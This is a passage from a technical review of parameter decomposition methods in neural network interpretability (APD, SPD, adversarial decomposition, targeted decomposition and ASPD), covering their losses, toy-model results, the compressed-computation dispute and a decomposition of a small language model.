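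The formula also determines when two pieces should be one component. If two rank-one pieces are always active together, listing them separately takes 36 bits in the example above, and listing them as one component takes 26. If they are sometimes active separately, merging them wastes bits on those inputs. With these numbers, merging two equally common pieces saves bits overall only if each is active on more than about 62% of the inputs on which the other is. A larger α raises this threshold until every component has rank one, while an α of zero merges everything back into the original network. Braun and colleagues treat α as a setting for the resolution of the decomposition.

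The derivation has gaps. It does not count the bits needed to write down the components' own weights. It also counts bits for a separate strength for each rank-one piece, although the method computes only one attribution for the whole component. The principle motivates the method but does not prove that the shortest description in this sense consists of the network's real mechanisms.

### How the method works

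Gradient descent cannot directly minimise a rank or a count of components, because both jump from one whole number to the next. APD uses smoother substitutes. It starts with C vectors, P_1 to P_C, each with as many entries as θ*, and trains them with three losses. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components:

L_faithfulness = Σ_l,i,j (θ*_l,i,j − Σ_c P_c,l,i,j)²

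The indices i and j give the row and column of an entry in matrix l.

For each input, the method then estimates how much every component matters. An exact answer would require running the network with every possible combination of components removed, so Braun and colleagues use gradients. The gradient ∂f_o/∂θ_l,i,j is the rate at which output o changes with one weight. Multiplying it by the component's entry for that weight, and summing over all the weights, gives an estimate of how much the output depends on the component. The attribution combines these estimates for all d outputs:

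A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σ_o ( Σ_l,i,j ∂f_o(x, θ*)/∂θ_l,i,j · P_c,l,i,j )² )

Next comes the top-k step. The method keeps the k components with the highest attributions, adds them up, and runs the network again with only the resulting weights, κ(x):

κ(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) P_c

L_minimality = D(f(x, θ*), f(x, κ(x)))

Here s_c(x) is 1 for the components the method keeps and 0 for the others, and D measures how far apart the two outputs are, using squared error or KL divergence, for example. Training on this loss makes the few kept components sufficient on their own. In practice, the method selects components across a whole batch. With k = 1.28 and a batch of 2,048 inputs, it keeps the 2,621 highest attributions in the batch, so some inputs get more components than others.

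The simplicity loss is a penalty on the singular values of the components in use. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces whose read vectors are all at right angles to each other, as are their write vectors. The singular values are the sizes of these pieces, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. The loss is

L_simplicity = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l,m |λ_c,l,m|^p

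where λ_c,l,m is the m-th singular value of component c in matrix l. If p is less than 1, the loss is smaller when the same total is concentrated in fewer singular values. With p = 0.9, singular values of 2 and 0 cost 1.87, while 1 and 1 cost 2. Computing a singular value decomposition of every component at every step would be slow, so Braun and colleagues store each component as a sum of outer products and use the product of the two vectors' lengths as a stand-in for the singular value.

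The full loss is L_faithfulness + β L_minimality + α L_simplicity. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also train the selected components to reproduce some of the hidden activations, because the components might otherwise reach the right output by a different computation from the original network's. Theories of computation in superposition predict that unused components add noise that the nonlinearity later removes. If they are right, it would be a mistake to reproduce all of the hidden activations, and how many to match is an open problem.

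A decomposition can also satisfy faithfulness and minimality without revealing anything about how the network works. Suppose all but one of the components are unrelated networks, each good at one of the original's tasks, and the last component is whatever makes the sum equal θ*. The components are then perfectly faithful, and one of them is enough for any input. Braun and colleagues exclude such cases by calling components inactive only if they can be removed to any degree and in any combination without changing the output. APD approximates this test with attributions, which take less computation, whereas its successors test partial ablations.

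### An example with three features in two dimensions

The toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The matrix W compresses the input x into fewer dimensions, and its transpose Wᵀ expands it back. In a small example without the biases b, W has the columns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), which are the earlier directions for red, green and blue. If red has the value 0.8 and the other features are absent, Wx is (0.8, 0). Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product with each column and gives (0.8, −0.4, −0.4). ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, which gives (0.8, 0, 0).

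If the green and blue columns are set to zero, the compressed vector is still (0.8, 0), the expanded one is (0.8, 0, 0), and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The red column alone gives the same output as the full network because, in the full network, ReLU removes the interference from the other columns. Braun and colleagues therefore take the model's mechanisms to be matrices that each contain one column of W and zeros elsewhere. These matrices add up to W, each has rank one, and the network needs only the ones whose features are present in the input. For instance, if red and green are both 0.8, the full network outputs (0.4, 0.4, 0), and so do the red and green components without the blue one.

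In this example, the gradient attribution identifies the right component but overstates its effect. The network uses the red column once in W and once in Wᵀ, so the output for red is 0.8 times the column's squared length. The gradient estimate is therefore 1.6, although removing the red component lowers the output by 0.8. The green and blue components get attributions of zero.

Singular value decomposition cannot find these three components. It splits a matrix into at most as many pieces as the matrix's smaller dimension, so it splits W into only two. In one valid pair, the first piece reads (1, −0.5, −0.5) and writes (1, 0), and the second reads (0, 0.866, −0.866) and writes (0, 1). If green is 0.8, the full network outputs (0, 0.8, 0). The first piece alone gives (0, 0.2, 0.2), and the second alone gives (0, 0.6, 0). The network needs both pieces to represent green, so neither is a good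 candidate for a mechanism.

### Results on toy networks

Braun and colleagues applied APD to two trained models, one with five features in two dimensions and one with forty features in ten. For each column of W, they measured the cosine similarity with the best-matching component, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction. The average was 0.998 for the smaller model and 0.996 for the larger one. But the components' columns were only 0.893 and 0.935 times as long as the originals. Since the components still added up to W, the rest of each column must have ended up in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that this mixing helps reproduce the interference in the original output. The smaller model was also difficult to decompose, and they got its result only by computing the attributions from the learned components instead of the original weights.

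Another toy network was designed to compute more functions than it has neurons, which is called compressed computation. It has 100 inputs between −1 and 1, each present only 1% of the time, and it should output x_i + ReLU(x_i) for each input x_i. A fixed random matrix maps the inputs to a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, an MLP layer with 50 neurons adds its output to the stream, and the transpose of the random matrix maps the stream to the outputs. The stream already carries x_i, so the MLP layer only has to compute 100 ReLU functions. The trained network used combinations of neurons and treated all 100 inputs about equally, rather than using the obvious solution of one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignoring the others. Its outputs were not very accurate. For one input with the value 1, the output was about 1.6 instead of 2.

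Braun and colleagues took the 100 functions to be the network's true mechanisms. They gave APD 130 components because components often died in training, meaning that no input could activate them. For each function, APD found a component that used the same neurons as the original network. To check that the components worked independently, the researchers removed half of them at random. The error rose only slightly when they kept the components for the inputs that were present, but a great deal when they removed those too.

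Some components also partly computed another function, so removing them caused errors whenever that function's input was present. The top-k step made it hard to separate functions cleanly. With k at 1.28 and an average of one input present at a time, APD usually had to activate more components than there were inputs, and it spread some functions over several components. Lowering k to 1 reduced this spreading but produced more components that fully computed two functions.

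The two-layer version of the network has 25 neurons in each of two MLP layers. APD again found components for individual functions, and these used neurons in both layers. This is an advantage of working in weight space, because one component can contain a whole computation even if the network spreads it over several layers. However, components that computed two functions instead of one were more common than in the one-layer network. Restricting each component to rank one in each matrix prevented this, because computing two of these functions takes a higher rank. The restriction also nearly stopped functions from spreading over several components.

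The least convincing result came from a network that Braun and colleagues wrote by hand. It approximates four trigonometric functions, using ten neurons for each, and has a separate input to switch each function on. Most weights in each component belonged to a single function, but some output weights of two functions ended up in the wrong components. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example from many runs and that small changes in the settings made a large difference. They suggest that APD may have struggled because the network was hand-written rather than trained.

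### Cost, tuning and the bias towards single layers

Each component in APD can be as large as the whole network, so the memory grows as N² if the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights N. Splitting a language model with 67 million weights into 10,000 full-sized components would mean storing 670 billion numbers. Computing the attributions also takes a separate backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) for every output, and a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary. Braun and colleagues reply that training dictionaries for every layer and working out the connections between them might take just as many computing resources. But they accept that APD in its original form is suitable only for toy models.

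The need for tuning is a more serious weakness. APD often required extensive adjustment before it found the right components, and the weight on the simplicity loss ranged from 0.7 to 20 across the experiments. Researchers can adjust the settings on a toy network until the mechanisms they expect appear, but they don't know which mechanisms to expect in a language model, so they couldn't tell which settings were right. Braun and colleagues did find that larger toy models were less sensitive to the settings, perhaps because they had less interference.

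Gradients may also be unreliable in transformers. If an attention head gives nearly all its attention to one position, small changes to its query and key matrices have almost no effect, so the gradients are close to zero. But removing those matrices could still change the output a lot. None of the toy networks had attention heads, so the experiments did not test this.

Finally, the simplicity loss favours components that stay within one layer. It adds up the ranks of a component's matrices, so a computation that has rank one in a single layer may have rank two if it is spread over two. Braun and colleagues want components to reflect the learned algorithm and not the architecture, so this is a flaw by their own standard. They suggest that a measure from singular learning theory might replace rank, but call the idea speculative.

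### The dispute over compressed computation

The compressed computation results are good evidence for APD only if the network has 100 mechanisms. Braun and colleagues avoided the established term "computation in superposition", which refers to relying on sparse inputs to compute more nonlinear functions than there are neurons. They suspected that their network depended less on sparsity than this would require. An analysis from 2025 gave a stronger reason for doubt. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue that the network performs well because of an accident of its design. Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on APD, co-wrote the paper.

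The accident is interference from the fixed random matrix, whose directions for any two inputs typically have a dot product of about 0.03 or −0.03. The MLP layer has to correct for this. Bhagat and colleagues prove that training the original network is equivalent to training the MLP layer alone on the target

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the entries of M, the mixing matrix, are the negatives of those dot products, with zeros on the diagonal.

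The network benefited from the extra term, even though the term seems to make the task harder. Computing 50 ReLU functions perfectly and ignoring the other 50 gives an average loss of 0.0833 per function when its input is present. (The loss for an ignored function is 1/6, because negative inputs cause no error and the average of x² over the positive ones is 1/3.) The original network beat that figure, which suggested that it was computing more than 50 functions. When Bhagat and colleagues removed M from the target, networks trained on sparse inputs no longer beat it. With random mixing matrices, the loss fell as the typical size of the entries increased to about 0.03, then rose at larger sizes. When they took a network trained with M and continued its training without M, the loss immediately returned to that of the 50-function solution, so the network's method still depended on the mixing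 after the network had learned it.

The neurons' read and write directions also lay mostly in a 50-dimensional space that M determines. Bhagat and colleagues used M alone to construct a set of weights that beat the 50-function solution but performed worse than the trained network. They have not fully explained how the trained network works.

These findings undermine the claim that the correct decomposition was known in advance. The network still responds to all 100 inputs, and APD's components are still largely independent in the ablation test. But if the weights are mainly suited to M, the 100 ReLU functions may not be the network's real mechanisms, and recovering them is weaker evidence that APD finds real mechanisms. The problem probably applies to the two-layer network too, because it has the same kind of random matrix and the same target, although Bhagat and colleagues analysed only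 the one-layer version. The results on the toy model of superposition are unaffected.

A newer version of the task does seem to require computation in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the connection that carries the inputs past the MLP layer, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x). They then trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalises large errors more. For example, errors of 1 and 0 have a lower sum of squares than two errors of 0.8 (1 against 1.28), but a higher sum of fourth powers (1 against 0.82). The network computed only half of the 100 functions when trained on squared error, but computed all of them about equally well when trained on the fourth power. The best solution they tried that did not use superposition had a loss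 26 times as high.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of how this network operates. Each input activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. The output matrix identifies the input from the set of active neurons. For pairs of inputs with sets of the same size, they moved the activity caused by one input onto the other input's neurons, and the strongest output was always the one for the other input. Given the sets, a description with three adjustable numbers came within 13% of the trained network's loss, though they cannot fully explain the remaining differences. They plan to test APD and its successor on this network, where researchers have a much better idea of what the correct answer is.

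## Stochastic and adversarial parameter decomposition

APD's successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), has the same aim. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey changed the form of the parts and how to decide which ones are needed for a given input, because these had caused much of APD's memory use and need for tuning.

### Causal importance and random masks

SPD splits each weight matrix W^l separately into rank-one pieces, which the researchers call subcomponents:

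W^l ≈ Σ_c u_c^l (v_c^l)ᵀ

Here v_c^l is the direction that subcomponent c reads and u_c^l the direction it writes. As before, a matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million entries, but each of its subcomponents takes only 3,840 numbers. However, the method splits any mechanism that spans several layers or has a rank above one, and researchers have to group the pieces afterwards.

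SPD also drops the gradient attributions and the top-k step. Instead, it learns to predict how much of each subcomponent can be removed on a given input without changing the network's output. It expresses this prediction as a number g from 0 to 1, called the causal importance. Removing any fraction up to 1 − g should leave the output unchanged, so all of the subcomponent can be removed if g is 0, up to 5% if g is 0.95, and none if g is 1. A very small neural network for each subcomponent computes g from the dot product of the read direction and the incoming activations.

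To check these predictions, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a mask

m_c^l = g_c^l + (1 − g_c^l) r_c^l

where r_c^l is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between g and 1. With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, for example, it is 0.6, and the subcomponent has 60% of its normal strength. SPD runs the network with the masked weights W′^l = Σ_c m_c^l u_c^l (v_c^l)ᵀ and compares the output with the original's. It draws new random numbers at every training step, so it tries a wide range of full and partial ablations over the course of training.

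The total loss is

L_SPD = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_stochastic + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ L_importance

The faithfulness loss is the same as APD's, averaged over all the weights. The stochastic loss measures how much the masks change the output, and the layerwise loss does the same with masks in only one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The importance loss is Σ |g_c^l|^p, summed over all subcomponents. Minimizing it lowers each g until removing more of the subcomponent would noticeably change the output. Without this loss, training could set every g to 1, and the masks would never remove anything. Splitting a needed subcomponent in half does not lower the importance loss, because both halves are then needed and the subcomponent's contribution to the loss doubles.

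### Why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

Suppose a network gives a token a score of 10, and two of its parts contribute +3 and −3 to that score. Removing both leaves the score at 10. Removing only the +3 part gives 7, removing only the −3 part gives 13, and halving the +3 part gives 8.5. Someone who tested only the joint removal would conclude that the network needs neither part. SPD and its successor use the stricter rule that Braun and colleagues proposed, under which the output must stay the same whenever the important parts are kept, even if the other parts are partly or fully removed. By this rule, both parts are important.

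If either of two redundant parts is enough to produce the right word, the network can do without one as long as it keeps the other. Only one of them then needs a high importance, and the rule does not determine which. Removing a high-importance part by itself also may not change the output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey point out that later layers sometimes make up for what is missing.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) show why the stricter rule is necessary with a more extreme version of Braun and colleagues' example, in which the components were unrelated networks. Each training input x gets an invented component θ_x that gives the same output on x as the whole network. Its importance is 1 on x and 0 on every other input. As before, one last component makes up the difference from the original weights, and its importance is 0 everywhere. This decomposition is faithful to the weights, uses a single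 component per input and reproduces every output exactly. But it is a lookup table that someone could build without looking inside the network.

A network with two weights shows how the rule excludes such cases. Suppose the weights are (1, 1), so the network adds its two inputs, and the training data are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both have a correct output of 1. The made-up component (1, 5) gives 1 on (1, 0), and (7, 1) gives 1 on (0, 1). A third component, (−7, −5), brings the total to (1, 1). On (1, 0), the other two components are supposed to be irrelevant because (1, 5) gives the correct output by itself. But leaving in (7, 1) changes the weights to (8, 6) and the output to 8. A test has to try other combinations to find this error, because the output stays correct when all the unimportant components are removed together.

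Bushnaq and colleagues want this rule because, if it holds, the components that explain one input can be combined with those that explain another and still give the right output on both. Researchers could then build up from explaining single inputs to explaining whole behaviours, and perhaps eventually the whole network. The lookup table does not allow this, since its two components together output 8 and 6 instead of 1 and 1.

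Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares SPD to Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without making it fall. The comparison fits quite well, because a block that is safe to remove now may not be safe to remove after others are gone.

### Results on toy networks

On the toy models of superposition that Braun and colleagues had used, SPD recovered the columns of W almost exactly. The cosine similarity was 1.000 for both the model with five features in two dimensions and the one with forty in ten, only slightly better than APD's. The recovered columns were also closer to the right length, at 0.993 and 1.010 times the originals, compared with 0.893 and 0.935 for APD. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute this to the importance loss, which penalises g rather than the size of the weights, so it does not shrink the subcomponents as APD's simplicity loss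 did.

They then made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between W and Wᵀ. Braun and colleagues expected a transcoder to keep splitting features at this kind of linear step. With 20 subcomponents available for each matrix, SPD used five for W, one per feature, and two for the identity matrix, the minimum for a rank-two matrix. It also found the expected number of subcomponents in the larger model. APD failed on this task.

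The results on the compressed computation network are harder to interpret. SPD split the MLP layer's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function, as APD had. APD had also split the output matrix into about 100 components for separate functions, but SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that were all active together, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey read as one component of rank 50. They say they did not know in advance which answer was right. They prefer SPD's because it reproduces the network's computations more cleanly, and they think APD's split resulted from a poor choice of k. That is plausible, so a result that Braun and colleagues had presented as a success for weight decomposition was probably half wrong. Bhagat and colleagues' doubts about whether the 100 functions are this network's real mechanisms also apply to SPD's account of the input matrix.

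SPD also handled a version with 102 functions and 51 neurons across three layers, which had been too difficult for APD, though the results for the two- and three-layer networks depended on the random seed. The weight on the importance loss still needed tuning. A single input activated many subcomponents if the weight was too low, while too high a weight pushed the importance values well below 1, made the output inaccurate, and split the output matrix into roughly one piece per function. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that this splitting largely disappeared when they corrected an implementation detail that had allowed slightly negative masks.

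### Small transformers and two facts in GPT-2

In SPD's original form, the importance of a subcomponent at one position cannot depend on the rest of the text. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", where the second "bank" is probably more important for what follows, but the two could get the same importance. They therefore added a small attention network so that g could take the other positions into account.

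One test of SPD used a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLP layers. A marker token appeared twice in each input sequence, once at a random position and once at the end, and the model had to predict the token that had followed the first marker. The mechanism for doing this, called an induction head, has two steps. At the position after the first marker, the model records that the previous token was a marker. At the final marker, it then finds that position and copies its token. SPD found a single subcomponent for each query and key matrix and for the first layer's value matrix. It found 11 for the second layer's value matrix, with about five active at a time, presumably because this matrix has to distinguish between 128 possible tokens. The decomposed model's outputs matched the original's very closely, but its first-layer attention pattern matched less well,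 with a KL divergence of 0.385.

Christensen and Smith also applied SPD to GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's subcomponent directions in the original model made it much less likely to name that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other athlete. The model could still complete "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods" afterwards, so the suppression seems to have affected only the link from athlete to sport.

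Two sentences are very little data and leave most of the network unused. Christensen and Smith explain that training can then write new computations into the unused parts instead of describing the existing ones. They masked random subsets of layers to discourage this. The suppression test is better evidence because it used the original weights, but it covers only two facts. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this work as a decomposition of a single layer, and add that nobody had measured how well an SPD decomposition of a language model would withstand deliberately harmful ablations.

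### From random to adversarial ablations

Random masks test the average case, which can be much better than the worst. Suppose 10,000 subcomponents judged unimportant each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a token's score, with equal numbers of each. Under random masks, most of these contributions cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3 in either direction. Keeping all the positive contributions and removing all the negative ones gives a total of 50. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without a defence against such choices, they could find permitted masks that gave worse-than-random results.

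Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use), therefore searches for the worst masks during training. The search uses gradient ascent. It calculates how a small change in each r would affect the difference between the masked and original outputs, then moves every r in the direction that increases the difference. It resets any r below 0 to 0 and any r above 1 to 1. The search can't affect a subcomponent with g = 1, since its mask is 1 whatever r is. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importance values to reduce the difference in outputs.

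An unlimited search would be too strict. If unused circuits add a little noise, as theories of computation in superposition predict, a search could align all that noise, as in the example, and nearly every circuit would then count as important on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues want masks that do harm on many inputs, rather than ones tuned to the noise on a single input. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore use the same r for a subcomponent on every text in a batch. During training, they carry one set of values over from batch to batch and update it with three steps of gradient ascent each time. They admit that this shortcut is unprincipled, because training might trap the search where it does little damage, so each evaluation starts with new values and takes more steps. They do not have a satisfying answer to how much robustness a decomposition needs.

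One of their case studies shows how misleading the weaker test can be. Given an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", the model assigned a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket. Removing a group of subcomponents in the second attention layer reduced this to 0.015. The researchers then removed the same group from a reduced model built from the subcomponents they had identified as relevant. With the remaining subcomponents switched off, the probability stayed close to 1, as if the group did not matter. When they applied adversarial masks to the remaining subcomponents instead, it fell to 0.021, almost the same as in the original model.

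### The five losses

Adversarial parameter decomposition minimises

L_VPD = β₁ L_adversarial + β₂ L_stochastic + β₃ L_importance + β₄ L_frequency + β₅ L_remainder

For a batch of B texts with T positions each, the five terms are

L_adversarial = max_r (1/B) Σ_b D(f(x_b, W), f(x_b, W′_b(r)))

L_stochastic = (1/B) Σ_b D(f(x_b, W), f(x_b, W′_b(r))), with each r drawn uniformly from 0 to 1

L_importance = (1/BT) Σ_b,t,l,c |g_b,t,c^l|^p

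L_frequency = (1/BT) Σ_b,t,l,c |g_b,t,c^l|^p · log₂(1 + Σ_b′,t′ |g_b′,t′,c^l|^p)

L_remainder = (1/N) Σ_l,i,j (Δ_i,j^l)²

D is the KL divergence and N is the number of weights in the matrices. The adversarial and stochastic terms have the same form and differ only in how r is chosen. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the stochastic term because it prevents training from stalling early and from focusing on the worst cases while neglecting ordinary ones. The exponent p starts at 2, which makes training easier, and falls gradually to 0.4, which brings the importance loss closer to a count of nonzero importances. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum when p is 2, but about 0.4 when p is 0.4.

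The last term concerns the remainder, the difference between a weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents:

Δ^l = W^l − Σ_c u_c^l (v_c^l)ᵀ

Counting the remainder Δ^l as an extra component makes the components sum exactly to the network's weights. This would defeat the purpose of the decomposition if the network relied on Δ^l, especially since its rank can be higher than one. Its importance is therefore fixed at 0, so the network has to function with any amount of it removed. The loss also keeps it small.

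The frequency penalty addresses a weakness of rank as a measure of simplicity. Two rank-one matrices that share a read direction add up to another rank-one matrix, so a single subcomponent can contain two unrelated mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activation along its read direction was positive or negative. The importance loss does not favor separating them. If each mechanism is important at 32 positions and they never coincide, the importances sum to 64 whether or not the mechanisms share a subcomponent. In the frequency loss, a shared subcomponent contributes 64 × log₂(65), or about 385, while two separate ones contribute 2 × 32 × log₂(33), or about 323 (before dividing by BT). The researchers give a partial justification based on description length,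 that a frequently used subcomponent has to be specified more precisely, but they chose the formula largely because it worked.

The importance function also became much larger. A single eight-layer transformer replaced the tiny networks that had each served one subcomponent. It takes the original model's activations at all positions, including later ones, and predicts all the importance values together. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the original model has. Researchers can use the subcomponents without understanding this network, but they depend on it to determine when each one matters.

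### Grouping subcomponents into components

In the toy networks, researchers could see which subcomponents belonged together. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a clustering method based on description length. If there are k groups, and group i is important at s_i positions and has total rank r_i, the cost of the grouping is

L_MDL = Σ_i s_i (log₂ k + α r_i)

A group counts as important wherever any of its members does. The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups until one is left, usually choosing one of the mergers that give the lowest description length. It then returns to the point where further merging began to increase the description length. As in APD, α sets how readily pieces merge. With 10,000 groups and two equally common subcomponents that are each important on half of the other's positions, merging them reduces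 the description length if α is below about 6.6.

The researchers rarely used the resulting groups because they found most single subcomponents easy enough to interpret. They also did not tune α carefully. The algorithm groups only subcomponents that are important at the same position, so it can miss mechanisms such as induction heads, whose query and key parts work at different positions.

Grouping after training can also cause unneeded components to be treated as important. If the parts that contribute +3 and −3 in the earlier example belong to one component, that component contributes nothing and the network can do without it, but training tests the parts separately and marks both as important. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this matters much in practice.

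### A decomposition of a 67-million-weight language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and about 67 million weights on The Pile, a large collection of English text and code. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of the weights, but not the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores. They gave the decomposition 38,912 subcomponents, which take about 121 million numbers to store. APD would have needed 670 billion numbers to store 10,000 components.

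Only 9,972 of the subcomponents were in use at the end of training. On average, 205 of them had an importance above zero at any one position, or about nine per matrix. The last layer averaged 92 and the second only 19. This is a sparse description for matrices with ranks of up to 768, but 205 parts per token are still a lot for a person to follow.

The table shows how well the subcomponents reproduced the model's predictions. For each loss, the right-hand column gives the share of training compute the original model had used when it reached that loss.

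| Subcomponents in use | Cross-entropy loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, with g itself as the mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

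The loss of 2.72 shows that the remainder does very little. The row for g above 0 matters more because it includes only the subcomponents that the method identifies as important. There the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 6.7% to 5.3%. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after less than an eighth of its training, so the important subcomponents leave out a good deal of what it learned later.

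Bushnaq and colleagues could easily have improved that figure by training on it. They chose not to, because a decomposition such as the lookup table can do almost perfectly on this test without capturing the model's computation. Christensen and Smith did train with g as the mask, so the close match they report on the induction task is weaker evidence than it appears.

The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues found was for GPT-4, which recovered 10% of its compute when a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents replaced the activations at one layer. Their own method recovers 8 to 27% while decomposing every layer. But we can't conclude much from this comparison, because the two models differ enormously in size and, as the researchers acknowledge, the measure depends on how efficiently each was trained.

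Their comparison with transcoders on the same model is more useful. They replaced all four MLP layers at once with sparse reconstructions and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active parts. The right way to count parts is not obvious, because a cross-layer latent writes to several layers, while each MLP layer has two matrices with their own subcomponents. They therefore used three measures: active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP output, and the total number of weights in the active parts. On all three, the subcomponents raised the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did.

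The comparison favours the subcomponents in at least one respect, because they were trained to reproduce the model's output, which the test measures, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce activations within each layer. The subcomponents' clear advantage disappeared when the training objectives matched. The transcoders were also trained on much less text, 500 million tokens compared with about 13 billion for the decomposition, and it is unclear how much they would have improved with more.

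### Intruder detection

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the interpretability of latents and subcomponents using a test called intruder detection. A language model reads several texts that activate the same latent or subcomponent and one "intruder" that does not, and has to pick out the intruder. If the latent or subcomponent responds to opening brackets, for example, a text without one should stand out. If it responds to unrelated things, the language model has to guess, with a 20% chance of being right.

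The test requires a definition of "active", and there are two candidates for subcomponents. One is the causal importance g. The other is the subcomponent's activation,

a_c^l = ‖u_c^l‖ (v_c^l · x^l)

where x^l is the vector that enters the matrix. The activation measures how strongly the subcomponent responds, even if later layers cancel its effect. The researchers found coherent patterns with both definitions but used causal importance for the intruder test.

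When the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained on activations, and better than transcoders trained on the model's output. The scores were much worse when they included the low values. They defend the threshold on the grounds that it hardly affects the model's predictions, and the loss does rise only from 2.94 to 2.95. The result shows that weight components can be about as interpretable as activation features, but not that they are more interpretable. The test also doesn't measure what a subcomponent does once it is active. And because the importance values come from a large separate network that sees the whole text, some of the subcomponents' apparent coherence may be due to that network.

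### What the decomposition leaves unexplained

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues called the adversarial method the state of the art in parameter decomposition, but its developers, Bushnaq and colleagues, say it does not yet explain how a network computes. They use the subcomponents to draw attribution graphs, much as others do with transcoder latents. A computational graph would also include the functions that compute each part's value from the values of earlier parts, so that one could calculate the output from the graph alone. The developers cannot build such a graph because they have not worked out how subcomponents combine at the nonlinearities. Their preliminary results suggest that these interactions are simpler than they might have been.

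There is also no principled measure of how simple a subcomponent is. The method looks for a short description of the weights the network uses on an input, but interpretability aims for a short description of the computation, and a few weights might do something complicated. Bushnaq and colleagues describe rank and the frequency penalty as proxies for simplicity and say they have no reason to think these are the best ones. The frequency penalty addresses one known failure of rank, but there may be other failures that nobody has noticed.

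The model is also small, even compared with the open models that others study with transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model, three of them extensively. Tuning is still an improvement on APD, because researchers can judge a run by its adversarial loss and the number of active subcomponents without knowing the right mechanisms in advance. However, the decomposition failed when the researchers searched for harmful masks with many more steps than in training. They expect a better search method to help.

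Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) propose a method that requires less computation in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. Their targeted parameter decomposition identifies only the subcomponents that process data the researcher chooses, from a single prompt to a large category of text. A high-rank catch-all component handles everything else. They tested the method on toy models and on language models trained on The Pile, and report that it recovers reproducible and mechanistically faithful circuits. From a four-layer transformer, they extracted a smaller model that handles only CSS, the code that styles web pages. The method could make it practical to study larger models one behaviour at a time, but it leaves any mechanism that the chosen data do not use unseparated in the catch-all component.

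## Joint decompositions and other ways to divide the weights

A rank-one piece of a weight matrix reads from one direction in activation space and writes to another. Cao and colleagues therefore treat features and weight components as parts of one description, in which activations hold information and weights read it, transform it and write the result. They think the two are complementary, since a dictionary of latents doesn't identify the weights that produce or use a feature, and activations can help to choose among the many ways of splitting a matrix.

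### Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition

Their method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), splits a matrix W into rank-one subcomponents and gives each one a gate, g, which is either 0 or 1. When the vector x_t enters the matrix at position t, the subcomponents produce

ŷ_t = Σ_c g_t,c (v_c · x_t) u_c

As before, v_c is the read direction and u_c the write direction. The gate determines when the subcomponent is active.

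Ideally, each subcomponent would be linked to only a few features. Cao and colleagues define these links by intervention. A subcomponent's write effect on a feature is the change in the feature's activation when they remove the subcomponent, and its read effect is the change in the gate when they remove the feature. Training on these effects directly would mean testing every pair of subcomponent and feature at every training step. Their smallest experiment has 24,576 of each, or about 604 million pairs.

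They avoid this by giving each subcomponent a feature of its own. An encoder like that of a sparse autoencoder turns a vector r_t from the residual stream into a sparse list of feature strengths. The gate of subcomponent c is 1 if the strength of feature c is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The method then minimises

L_ASPD = L_internal + λ_act L_act + λ_sparse L_sparse

L_internal = E[ (1/T) Σ_t ‖W x_t − ŷ_t‖² ]

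L_act = E[ (1/T) Σ_t ‖r_t − r̂_t‖² ]

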